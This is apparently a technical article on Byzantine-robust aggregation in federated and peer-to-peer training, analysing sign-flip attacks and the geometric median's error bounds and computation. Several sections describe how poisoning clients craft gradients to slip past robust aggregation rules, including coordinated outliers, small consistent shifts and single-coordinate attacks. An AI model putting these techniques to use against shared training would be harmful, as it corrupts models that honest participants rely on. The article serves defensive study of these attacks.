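# Geometric median aggregation against sign-flip attacks in Byzantine collaborative learning, and the agreement problem in peer-to-peer training

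## Training a model together, and what a reversed gradient does to the average

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party, called a client, keeps its data on its own machines, computes a gradient from the data, and sends only the gradient to a server or to the other clients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model, that describes a proposed change to the model. The standard way to combine the gradients is to average them.

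A client that sends corrupted gradients, through a fault or on purpose, can spoil the averaged model for everyone. Researchers have therefore studied other ways to combine gradients, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Groups that train without a server also need a way to bring their members' separately computed results close together. Experimenters often test such methods against the sign-flip attack, in which a client computes its gradient correctly but sends its negative.

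### From local data to a shared update

Write the model's parameters as one vector $\theta$ with $d$ coordinates. For a data point $v$, the loss $q(\theta, v)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts $v$. Client $i$ draws its data from some distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$, and its local loss is the expected loss over that distribution:

$$Q_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{D}_i}[q(\theta, v)]$$

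The gradient $\nabla Q_i(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the local loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. This holds only if the gradient does not change too abruptly along the step. Analyses usually ensure this with a smoothness assumption, under which the gradients at two parameter vectors differ by at most a constant times the distance between the vectors.

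An exact gradient would take a pass through all of a client's data. Clients use a stochastic gradient instead, which means that they pick one data point or a small random batch and compute the gradient on that alone. The result is noisy, but its expected value equals the true gradient. In training iteration $\tau$, an aggregation rule turns the clients' stochastic gradients into a single vector $\hat g_\tau$, and the model moves against it:

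$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \theta_\tau - \gamma_\tau \, \hat g_\tau$$

The learning rate $\gamma_\tau$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) use this set-up to study the geometric median.

If there is a server, it collects the gradients, applies the aggregation rule, updates the model and sends the new parameters to all clients. McMahan and colleagues introduced this arrangement, called federated learning, for data too sensitive or too large to gather in one data centre. In one version, federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), the clients send gradients. In the other, federated averaging (FedAvg), each client updates its own copy of the model, possibly several times, and then sends its parameters to the server, which averages them. A sign flip has a different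 effect in each version.

Peer-to-peer training has no server. Every client sends its gradient to every other client, applies the aggregation rule to whatever gradients arrive, and updates its own copy of the model. Cambus and colleagues argue against using a server because it has to send a large model to every client in each iteration, it picks one update that may suit some clients badly, and training stops if it fails. The communication argument is weaker than it looks, though. With ten clients, an iteration with a server moves ten gradients to the server and ten models back, while a full exchange among peers moves ninety gradients, and each client carries about the load that the server carried alone. The peers also need an agreement procedure to keep their ten copies of the model in sync.

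Clients' gradients depend on the data each client holds. If every client draws from the same distribution, the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and honest gradients differ only by sampling noise. Training together still helps because each client has less to compute. If the distributions differ from client to client, the data are non-i.i.d., and honest gradients differ even without noise. Hospitals are the usual example. Privacy rules stop them from pooling patient records, and, as MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) points out, no two hospitals see the same patients with the same conditions. Such clients also have the most to gain from training together, because each lacks information that is in the others' records.

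### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client may send anything, or nothing, to anyone. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must coordinate even though some are traitors. All other clients are honest, meaning they follow the protocol and send what they compute. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $f$ the number of Byzantine clients. Honest clients do not know $f$, so they assume an upper limit $t$, and the aggregation rule is built to withstand up to $t$ Byzantine clients. Peer-to-peer methods typically require $t < n/3$, which for ten clients allows at most three.

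The definition does not depend on motive, so it also covers unintentional faults. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local datasets as causes, alongside attackers. In the hospital case, a badly trained doctor who labels records wrongly does damage without meaning to. A method that withstands arbitrary behaviour withstands all of these, so its designer does not have to guess which one will occur.

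Theorists also assume that Byzantine clients know a great deal. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, lets them know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other clients propose, and lets them coordinate. Real attackers will often know less, but theorists make this assumption so that a guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

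Some systems weight each client by the amount of data it has used. Cambus and colleagues weight all clients equally, because a Byzantine client could claim an enormous dataset and get an enormous weight.

For a long time, the organisers of large training runs over the internet admitted only participants they had vetted, but that has changed. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, with contributors who needed nobody's approval to join. At least 70 took part over the whole run. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates at each step, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model.

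The aggregation rule in that run was a plain mean. Each client trained its copy for 30 local steps and sent the compressed change, and all clients then applied the average of the selected changes. Before the averaging, a validator tested contributions on small batches of data to see whether they lowered the loss. It also checked whether each contribution helped more on the data assigned to its client than on other data, which catches copying. The system scaled contributions relative to their median length so that no client could dominate the average with a large update. A reversed update has a normal length, so the scaling would leave it unchanged, but it should raise the loss and so score badly with the validator. This defense depends on a central validator, which a group of equal peers does not have.

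*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributing machines trained over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The system averages parameters instead of gradients. Contributors only send their values, and the operator's machines do all the averaging. A gatekeeper verifies the software of anyone who joins, to guard against malicious behaviour. The system keeps contributors out of the averaging more for reliability than to guard against malice, because if one left in the middle of a round, the part of the average assigned to it would be lost. Both runs opened participation but kept a trusted centre for averaging, the step at which a corrupted vector can do harm.

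### Why no fixed weighting is safe

The validator and the gatekeeper would be unnecessary if some cleverly weighted average could absorb a bad gradient. Blanchard and colleagues proved that none can. Take any rule that multiplies each client's vector $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero weight $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the output to be some vector $U$ of its choice. It sends

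$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

Multiplying this by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other terms cancels every honest contribution and leaves $U$, which completes the proof. The plain mean is the case where every weight equals $1/n$.

Suppose ten clients train a model by averaging their gradients, and nine of them send the same gradient $g$. The tenth, a Byzantine client, can reverse the update by sending $-19g$. The sum is then $9g - 19g = -10g$, so the average is $-g$, and the model takes a step of gradient ascent of the same size as the descent step it would have taken if all ten had sent $g$.

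The result depends on the attacker's knowledge, because a client that cannot see the other vectors cannot move the average exactly to a chosen target. It can still wreck the model by sending a vector so large that the honest ones hardly affect the average. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) similarly note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that when parameters are averaged, one compromised device is enough to manipulate the global model arbitrarily.

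Setting the Byzantine client's weight to zero would solve the problem, but it requires knowing which client is Byzantine. A rule can avoid this requirement by making a vector's influence depend on where it lies relative to the others, and such a rule cannot be linear. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several such vectors. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof for MultiKrum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

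### A plain sign flip on identical gradients

The sign flip is a much weaker attack than the one in the proof. The Byzantine client computes its gradient as an honest client would and then reverses the sign, so it doesn't need to know anything about the other clients.

Suppose first that all clients compute the same gradient $g$. Then $n-f$ of them send $g$, the other $f$ send $-g$, and the mean is

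$$\frac{(n-f)\,g - f g}{n} = \frac{n-2f}{n}\, g$$

For $n=10$ this is $0.8g$ with one Byzantine client and $0.6g$ with two. The direction is still right. The model takes the same path as before with shorter steps, as if someone had lowered the learning rate by 20 or 40 per cent. To reverse the mean by plain flips, Byzantine clients would have to outnumber the honest ones. (A client that sends nothing, which a server can count as the zero vector, does half as much harm: the mean is $0.9g$ with one silent client in ten.)

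A Byzantine client can enlarge the flip and send $-s g$ for some factor $s$ greater than one. The mean is then

$$\frac{n - f - s f}{n}\, g$$

and it vanishes at $s = (n-f)/f$. For ten clients that is 9 with one Byzantine client and 4 with two. Any larger factor turns descent into ascent. The table gives the multiple of $g$ that remains after averaging ten gradients.

| Byzantine clients | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 9 |
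|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

A vector nine times as long as the others is easy to spot, and Cambus and colleagues note that scaling up the flipped gradient makes it easier to remove the attacker over time. This is why they care about the plain flip, which keeps the length of an ordinary gradient.

Noise in stochastic gradients often hides a plain sign flip, even though the flip reverses the gradient's direction. Write each honest gradient as $g + \xi_i$, where the noise terms $\xi_i$ are independent, average to zero and have expected squared length $d\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance between two honest gradients is then $2d\sigma^2$, while that between an honest gradient and a flipped one is $2d\sigma^2 + 4\lVert g \rVert^2$. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, these distances are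 200 and 204 times $\lVert g \rVert^2$, a difference of two per cent. Larger batches reduce the noise and make the flip easier to see, but require more computation.

Noise also makes the slowdown somewhat worse than a factor of 0.8. Flipping the sign of a noise term leaves its size unchanged, so the mean contains as much noise as before but less signal. Raising the learning rate to compensate would amplify both. To restore the original signal-to-noise ratio, every client would have to enlarge its batch by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, about 1.6, if one client in ten flips its gradient, or by about 2.8 if two do. This requires substantial extra computation, but training still moves toward the right solution.

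### What changes when clients hold different data

The reassuring part of that arithmetic depends on the gradients being the same for everyone. Let $\bar g_H$ be the mean of the honest gradients, and $\bar g_B$ the mean of what the Byzantine clients computed before they flipped it. The average over all clients is now

$$\frac{n-f}{n}\,\bar g_H - \frac{f}{n}\,\bar g_B$$

If $\bar g_B$ points somewhere else than $\bar g_H$, the flip changes the direction of the update as well as its length. It can even stop progress without any enlargement. To first order, the honest clients' joint loss falls only if the update has a positive inner product with $\bar g_H$, and this fails once

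$$\frac{\langle \bar g_B, \bar g_H \rangle}{\lVert \bar g_H \rVert^2} \geq \frac{n-f}{f}$$

The threshold on the right is still 9 or 4 for ten clients. The fraction on the left replaces the factor $s$, and it is large whenever the honest gradients mostly cancel each other while the Byzantine client's gradient remains long.

Such cancellation is normal late in training on non-i.i.d. data, where the best model for the group is a compromise that is not optimal for any single client. At this compromise, the honest gradients sum to zero but are not individually zero, and the gradient that the Byzantine client reverses is generally not zero either. Reversing it pushes training away from the compromise, and the model settles elsewhere. With i.i.d. data and no noise, all gradients shrink to zero together as the model approaches its optimum, so there is less and less to flip.

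A model with a single parameter shows how far. Let client $i$ have the loss $(\theta - a_i)^2/2$, so that its gradient is $\theta - a_i$ and its data favour the value $a_i$. Let $\bar a$ be the average favoured value among honest clients and $\bar b$ that among Byzantine clients. Setting the attacked mean to zero gives

$$\theta = \bar a - \frac{f}{n-2f}\,(\bar b - \bar a)$$

If $\bar b = \bar a$, the attack only slows convergence to the honest optimum. Otherwise the model ends up on the far side of that optimum from $\bar b$, and more iterations do not help. With ten clients, the model is displaced by an eighth of the gap between $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ if one client is Byzantine, a third if two are, and three quarters if three are.

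Real models have many parameters, and some may depend mostly on the data of one or two clients. For their most extreme data split, Cambus and colleagues sort images of handwritten digits by digit, cut them into 20 pieces, and give two pieces to each of ten clients. Each digit fills about two pieces. Suppose the two pieces for the digit 7 go to different clients and one of them flips its gradients. The contributions from images of a 7 then roughly cancel, and the average contains almost nothing from which to learn that digit, even though eight or nine of the ten clients are honest. If both pieces go to the flipping client, the average pushes the model away from recognising a 7, and no other client has images of a 7 to counteract this. Averaged over all ten digits, the attack still looks like a loss of 20 per cent, but the loss falls almost entirely on the digits that the Byzantine client holds.

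Non-i.i.d. data also make Byzantine clients harder to identify. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, observe that one can usually exclude outliers when data are homogeneous, because honest vectors resemble each other, but that they may not when data are heterogeneous. They illustrate this with six points in a plane, one of them far from the rest. That point may come from a Byzantine client or from an honest one with unusual data, and we can't tell which from the vectors alone. Discarding it protects against an attacker but may also exclude an honest client, such as the only hospital with rare cases.

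### Flipping parameters instead of gradients

In federated averaging the clients send parameters, and a Byzantine client that multiplies by minus one reverses the whole model. Suppose all clients start an iteration from the same $\theta_\tau$ and local training changes it by the same amount $\Delta_\tau$. The average is

$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \frac{n-2f}{n}\,(\theta_\tau + \Delta_\tau)$$

The factor is again 0.8 or 0.6, but in every iteration it now multiplies everything the model has learned so far. Without further learning, ten iterations would shrink each parameter to 11 per cent of its original value with one Byzantine client among ten, and to 0.6 per cent with two.

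Local training works against the shrinkage, and the two balance when $\Delta = \frac{2f}{n-2f}\,\theta$. To keep the parameters from shrinking, training has to enlarge each one by a quarter of its value in each iteration with one Byzantine client, and by two thirds with two. For a client that takes a single gradient step with learning rate 0.01, the balance point under one attacker is where the gradient equals $-25\,\theta$. Training without an attacker reaches the same point if the loss includes an added penalty of $12.5\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Engineers use such penalties to keep parameters from growing too large, but make them far smaller. In the Covenant run, a penalty of ordinary strength removed roughly a thousandth of one per cent of each parameter per local step.

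Near a good model, gradients on i.i.d. data are small, so a reversed gradient has little effect. A reversed model, however, does as much harm at the end of training as at the beginning, because its parameters are not small. Enlarging a reversed model is also more destructive than enlarging a reversed gradient. With one Byzantine client in ten and $s = 9$, the average is the zero vector, so a single iteration erases the model.

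All of this applies to the plain mean. In their work on centroids, Cambus and colleagues saw a single parameter-flipping client stop one robust rule from converging on homogeneous data. This is surprising, because the honest parameter vectors lie close together on such data and the reversed one sits on the opposite side of the origin, so robust rules should handle it well. They do not identify the cause. Whatever it is, a simple precaution is to send the change in the parameters instead of the parameters themselves, as the Covenant run did. A flipped change then cancels part of one step but leaves the existing model intact.

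### Attacks built for a particular defence

A sign-flip attack doesn't depend on the aggregation rule the honest clients use. An attacker who knows the rule can do better by working out which harmful vectors it would accept and sending one of them.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an early example involving a rule that selects the proposed vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The rule withstands one Byzantine client, but two or more can defeat it by working together. All but one of them send vectors conspicuously far from the honest group, which drags the overall mean towards them. The last one sends that displaced mean, and the rule selects it because the mean always minimises the sum of squared distances.

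Other attacks avoid looking unusual. MBZUAI describes one, called "a little is enough", in which attackers estimate the spread of the honest gradients and shift their own by an amount within that spread. The shifts always go the same way, so the error accumulates over many iterations while no single vector looks suspicious. In another, inner product manipulation, the attackers send the average of all honest gradients multiplied by a negative number. This resembles a sign flip, but it reverses the honest clients' average instead of the gradient from the attacker's own data. The difference is considerable on non-i.i.d. data, because the attack no longer depends on what data the attacker happens to have.

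Such attackers can hide larger changes in a single coordinate when the gradient has many coordinates. Rules that rely on Euclidean distance combine the deviations in all coordinates, and Fang and colleagues remark that a single parameter can strongly influence the total. Honest gradients with noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a vector at that distance looks ordinary even if its entire deviation is in one coordinate. With a million coordinates, that one entry can be off by more than a thousand times its normal noise.

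Sign flipping is therefore a fairly mild test of an aggregation rule. It is still useful because it needs no special knowledge, resembles what a simple programming error could produce, and is enough to mislead an average when clients hold different data. But good accuracy under sign flips is weak evidence that a rule will withstand an attacker who knows how the defence works. Against such an attacker, the relevant evidence is a proven limit on how far any $t$ vectors can move the result.

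## How the geometric median limits a corrupted gradient

The geometric median comes with such a limit. For vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, it is the point whose distances to them have the smallest sum:

$$\mu = \arg\min_{z \in \mathbb{R}^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - v_i \rVert$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of its distances to the vectors. Squaring those distances before adding them would give the mean instead, so the two rules differ only in how much a distant vector counts. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that in more dimensions it is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line.

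### Every vector pulls equally hard

A small step from $z$ towards $v_i$ shortens the distance between them by the length of the step, whether $v_i$ is close by or a million units away. The sum of distances therefore changes as if each vector pulled on $z$ with the same force, and it is smallest where the forces cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i - \mu}{\lVert v_i - \mu \rVert} = 0$$

El-Mhamdi and colleagues sum this up as "one voter, one vote with a unit force". Suppose a table has a hole at the position of each vector, with a string through each hole. The strings are knotted together above the table, and equal weights hang from their lower ends. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median. The knot would rest at the mean if springs replaced the weights. Springs pull harder the further they stretch, so a single client can drag the mean anywhere.

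The formula divides by zero if $\mu$ coincides with one of the vectors. That vector can then hold the knot in place against a force of up to one unit, so a point where $k$ vectors coincide is a geometric median exactly when the combined pull of the other vectors is at most $k$ units.

If $k$ of the $n$ vectors equal $g$ and $k > n/2$, the geometric median is $g$. Moving away from $g by a length $\delta$ adds $k\delta$ to the sum of distances from those $k$ vectors and reduces the distances from the others by at most $(n-k)\delta$ in total, which is less than $k\delta$. When ten clients have the same gradient $g$ and one of them flips its sign, the geometric median therefore stays at $g$, however much that client scales up the flipped gradient. The same is true with four Byzantine clients. It is also true if those four clients are honest but have different data, in which case their gradients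 have no effect on the result.

### Four vectors in the plane

Suppose three honest clients send the gradients $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,3)$. A fourth, Byzantine client computes $(2,2)$, flips the sign and sends $(-2,-2)$. From the point $(1,1)$, the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ lie in opposite directions, and so do $(3,3)$ and $(-2,-2)$. The unit vectors from $(1,1)$ toward the four gradients therefore sum to zero, which makes $(1,1)$ the geometric median. If the Byzantine client moves its vector further out along the same line, its direction from $(1,1)$ does not change, so the median stays where it is.

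The geometric median of the three honest vectors alone is the point where their pulls meet at angles of 120 degrees, which is $(1 + 1/\sqrt{3},\ 1 + 1/\sqrt{3})$, or about $(1.58, 1.58)$. The table also shows what happens if the fourth client does something else.

| Vectors | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest vectors only | (1.67, 1.67) | (1.58, 1.58) |
| With (2, 2), not flipped | (1.75, 1.75) | (2, 2) |
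| With (−2, −2) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 1) |
| With (−200, −200) | (−48.75, −48.75) | (1, 1) |
| With a copy of (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

The geometric median has only a modest advantage against a plain sign flip. It is 0.94 from the honest mean, while the mean of all four vectors is 1.30 away. The advantage becomes large only when the Byzantine vector is large.

In the last row, the Byzantine client copies $(3,3)$ and moves the median 1.89 away from the honest mean, twice as far as with the flip. The plain mean does much better here. Two of the four vectors are now at $(3,3)$, and a point that holds half of all vectors is always a geometric median. Copying has less effect in larger groups, but the example shows that the most harmful vector need not be an outlier.

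### A bound from the triangle inequality

How far can $f$ Byzantine clients move the geometric median of $n$ vectors? Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, give a short answer. Let $\bar g_H$ be the mean of the $n-f$ honest vectors, $D$ its distance from the median $\mu$ of all $n$ vectors, and $S$ the sum of the honest vectors' distances from $\bar g_H$. By the triangle inequality, every honest $v_i$ satisfies

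$$\lVert \mu - v_i \rVert \geq D - \lVert v_i - \bar g_H \rVert$$

and every Byzantine $v_b$ satisfies

$$\lVert \mu - v_b \rVert \geq \lVert v_b - \bar g_H \rVert - D$$

Let $R$ be the sum of the Byzantine vectors' distances from $\bar g_H$. Adding up all $n$ inequalities shows that the total distance from $\mu$ to the vectors is at least $(n-2f)D - S + R$. But $\mu$ minimises the total distance, so this total can be no larger than the one measured from $\bar g_H$, which is $S + R$. The term $R$ cancels, however large it is, and leaves $(n-2f)D \leq 2S$. Dividing by $n-2f$, and writing $S$ as $n-f$ times the mean honest distance, gives

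$$D \leq \frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f} \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \text{ honest}} \lVert v_i - \bar g_H \rVert$$

For ten clients, the factor is 2.25 with one Byzantine client, 2.67 with two, and 6 with four. With five, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no bound. No proof could give one, because if five clients send $g$ and five send $h$, every point on the segment between them has the same total distance to the ten vectors. This makes $h$ as good a median as $g$, and nothing in the vectors shows which five clients are honest. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of corrupted data at which its estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. For the geometric median it is one half, which is the best possible, as Cohen, Lee and colleagues note in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (2016).

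The bound is at most twice as large as it needs to be. Suppose five honest clients send the zero vector, while four honest clients and the Byzantine client send a vector $w$. The vectors are tied five to five, so a computation of the geometric median may return $w$. The honest mean is $\tfrac49 w$, so the median's error is then 1.125 times the mean honest distance, exactly half of what the bound allows. The same tie is possible for any even $n$ and any Byzantine minority.

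The error is a multiple of the honest vectors' spread, so it vanishes when they agree. When clients hold different data, some error remains however long they train. The factor multiplying the spread does not go to zero along with the share of Byzantine clients. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, measure the spread by the honest vectors' average distance from each other and find that the factor is at least one half in the worst case.

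### The smallest ball around the honest vectors

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) uses the centre of the smallest ball containing all honest vectors as its reference point, rather than the honest mean. Every honest vector lies within one radius of this centre so, by the same argument, the geometric median lies within $2(n-t)/(n-2t)$ radii of it.

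They also prove that no guarantee of 1.08 radii or less can hold. In their example, there are many clients, and about a third are Byzantine. Almost half of the honest clients send $(1,1)$, almost half send $(2,0)$, and one sends $(0,0)$. The smallest ball containing these vectors has centre $(1,0)$ and radius 1. Nearly all Byzantine clients send $(3,1)$, which makes three groups of equal size. The geometric median is then near $(2, 0.42)$, 1.086 radii from the centre.

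With a third of the clients Byzantine, the upper bound is 4, so the truth could be anywhere between 1.086 and 4. Thinking in terms of pulls narrows this down. Suppose the median lies $D$ radii from the centre, with $D > 1$. From there, the whole ball fits into a cone whose edge makes an angle of $\arcsin(1/D)$ with the line to the centre. Each honest vector therefore pulls towards the centre with a force of at least $\sqrt{1 - 1/D^2}$. The Byzantine vectors can resist with a force of at most $f$, so balance requires $(n-f)\sqrt{1-1/D^2} \leq f$, or

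$$D \leq \frac{n-f}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}$$

In large groups, Byzantine clients can come arbitrarily close to this limit if nearly all honest vectors sit at two suitable points on the ball's surface. With a third of the clients Byzantine, it is 1.155. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use the same expression in a convergence proof and note that it reaches 2 only when about 46 per cent of the vectors are corrupted. For ten clients, the two arguments give these bounds, in radii:

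| Byzantine clients | Triangle inequality | Angle of the pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.006 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.34 |

With one Byzantine client in ten, the geometric median can barely leave the ball that contains the honest gradients. This bound is tighter than the triangle inequality suggests, but a single honest client with unusual data can make the ball large.

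A stricter requirement would be that the result lie in the honest vectors' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of its inputs, but it can fall outside the honest hull when some inputs are Byzantine. Cambus and colleagues give an example with $t+1$ vectors at the origin, $t$ at $(1,0)$ and $t$ at $(0,1)$. For large $t$, the median is close to $(0.21, 0.21)$. If the clients at $(0,1)$ are Byzantine, the honest hull is the segment from the origin to $(1,0)$. The median lies above this segment, so the update's second coordinate is about 0.21 even though every honest client proposed zero there.

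### What an attacker can still do

Byzantine clients can place the median at a point $z$ exactly when the unit vectors from $z$ toward the honest gradients sum to a vector of length at most $f$. In that case, they only need to send $z$. They cannot place the median far from the honest gradients, because the unit vectors there point in roughly the same direction and their sum has length nearly $n-f$.

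Within that region, a Byzantine client can move the median farthest in the directions where the honest clients already disagree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that when many honest vectors lie almost on a line, the points that one client can reach form a very flat ellipsoid. Honest vectors on either side of the median pull against each other along the line, so a small extra force moves it a long way in that direction. If the median moves off the line, every honest vector pulls it back.

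El-Mhamdi and colleagues mainly studied participants who each want the result close to their own preferred vector, rather than saboteurs. They prove that such a participant can sometimes gain by misreporting, and that no fixed factor limits the gain in all cases. In their simplest example, lying brings the median about 1.15 times closer to the liar's preferred vector. Large gains require that vector to be in a very precise position, so they are unlikely to arise by chance.

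Attacks on a single coordinate are a more serious problem, because the bounds limit only the total length of the error. Suppose honest gradients have noise of size $\sigma$ in each of a million coordinates, and one Byzantine client among ten sends a huge value in one of them. Its pull on the median acts entirely along that coordinate, while the honest vectors pull almost entirely along the others. The forces balance only once the median has moved by about $105\sigma$ in the attacked coordinate. The total error is small compared with the distances between honest vectors, but it puts the update to that one parameter far outside the honest range.

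Noise also weakens the median's protection against a plain sign flip. When the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient $g$ and spreads over many coordinates, all ten vectors are almost equally far from the median. The median is then close to a plain average, and its component along $g$ is about $0.80g$, the same as the mean's. This component rises to about $0.91g$ when the noise is as long as the gradient, and to $0.99g$ when the noise is a tenth as long. Larger batches reduce the noise, so they help the median more than the mean, whose component along $g$ stays at $0.8g$ at any noise level.

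Enlarging the flip does not help the attacker here. When the noise is ten times the gradient, a ninefold flip completely cancels the gradient in the mean but leaves about $0.88g$ in the median, more than the plain flip leaves. The flipped vector is mostly noise, so most of its unit force on the median points in a random direction.

### Computing the median

The mean needs one pass through the vectors, and *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) calls its computation "almost free". The geometric median is harder to compute. Fermat posed the problem for three points in the early 1600s, and Torricelli soon found a ruler-and-compass construction. But Cohen and colleagues cite Bajaj's proof that even for five points, no formula built from arithmetic and roots can express the answer in general, so any practical method has to approximate it.

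Most people use a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, when he was 16 years old, according to Beck and Sabach (2014), in *Weiszfeld’s Method*. It follows from the balance of pulls. *RoPoLL* (2026), which applies the geometric median to panels of language models acting as judges, derives it by solving the balance equation for $\mu$ as if the distances in the denominators were known:

$$z_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\lVert z_k - v_i \rVert}$$

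Each step computes the distance from the current estimate $z_k$ to every vector, weights each vector by the inverse of its distance, and takes the weighted average as the next estimate. Because the weights depend on where the vectors lie, the proof that no fixed weighting is safe does not apply to this rule.

In the four-vector example, the iteration starts from the attacked mean $(0.75, 0.75)$. The distances to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are 1.46 each, the distance to $(3,3)$ is 3.18, and the distance to the Byzantine vector is 3.89. The weights are the inverses of these distances, 0.69, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.26, and the weighted average of the vectors is $(0.93, 0.93)$. The next two steps give $(0.98, 0.98)$ and $(0.99, 0.99)$. Each step reduces the error to less than a third of its previous value.

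The starting point matters more if the Byzantine vector is extreme. With $(-200,-200)$, the mean is $-48.75$ in each coordinate, and successive steps from there give $-18.5$, $-5.6$, $-0.9$, $0.6$ and $0.92$. Stopping after three steps would still give an update with the wrong sign. Starting from a point that the attacker cannot move far, such as the median of each coordinate, avoids this.

Weiszfeld's method fails if an estimate lands on one of the vectors, because that vector's weight is then infinite. Programmers usually put a floor $\nu$ under the distance, making the weight $1/\max(\nu, \lVert z_k - v_i \rVert)$. Pillutla and colleagues showed that this version minimises a smoothed sum in which a distance $r$ below $\nu$ counts as $r^2/(2\nu) + \nu/2$, which rounds off the sharp point of each distance function. Averaged over the vectors, the smoothing changes the objective by at most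 $\nu/2$. They also proved that the remaining excess over the minimum falls at least as fast as one over the number of steps. In practice, they reached a good solution in three to five steps. *RoPoLL* cites an older result by Vardi and Zhang, who proved that with a different modification of the method, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step unless the vectors lie on a line.

An approximate geometric median is good enough for robustness. If the computed point's average distance to the vectors exceeds the minimum by at most $\epsilon$, the bound on the point's position grows by only $\epsilon n/(n-2f)$, which is $1.25\epsilon$ when one client in ten is Byzantine.

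Pillutla and colleagues wanted to use the geometric median in federated learning with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' vectors. The protocol can carry out each Weiszfeld step because the step is a weighted average. The server broadcasts its current estimate, and each client computes its own weight and contributes its weighted parameters. Running three steps triples the communication. The method also relies on clients to report their weights truthfully. A Byzantine client might not, and Pillutla and colleagues say that their method does not cover that case. A server or peer that sees all the vectors can avoid this problem by computing the weights itself.

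In the simulations, corrupted clients sent parameters that made the average the negative of what it would otherwise have been. Training with the plain average diverged in all but one setting, where few clients were corrupted. Training with the geometric median converged without losing accuracy. When clients instead trained honestly on corrupted data, such as inverted images or reversed text, the median improved accuracy for a linear model but made little difference for neural networks.

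*SpectralKrum* (2025) argues that iterating takes a lot of computation for the long vectors of modern networks, but this seems overstated for small groups. One step takes about five arithmetic operations per client and parameter, so five steps with ten clients take about 250 per parameter. Computing a gradient takes roughly six per parameter for every training example, or 384 for a batch of 64. The median therefore adds noticeable work for small batches and hardly any for large ones. The paper also notes that when honest gradients form several clusters, the median may be a compromise that matches no client's descent direction, though the same is true of the mean.

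For very large numbers of vectors, Cohen and colleagues found an algorithm that comes within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the smallest total distance in time proportional to $nd\log^3(n/\epsilon)$. It replaces the sum of distances with a smooth approximation, which it makes more accurate in stages. Between stages, the minimiser can move far in only one direction, so the algorithm searches along that direction first and then corrects the position in the others. Its running time almost matches the time needed to read the input, but Pillutla and colleagues consider its practical value unclear.

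### The coordinate-wise median and the medoid

The coordinate-wise median avoids iteration by taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. In the four-vector example, the first coordinates are $-2$, $0$, $2$ and $3$, so their median is 1, the midpoint of the two middle values. The median of the second coordinates is also 1, so the result is $(1,1)$, which happens to equal the geometric median in this example.

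If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that coordinate. The geometric median lacks this guarantee, as the earlier example with vectors at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ illustrates. An attacker who puts a huge number into one coordinate therefore gains little against the coordinate-wise median, but may move the geometric median by a hundred times the noise.

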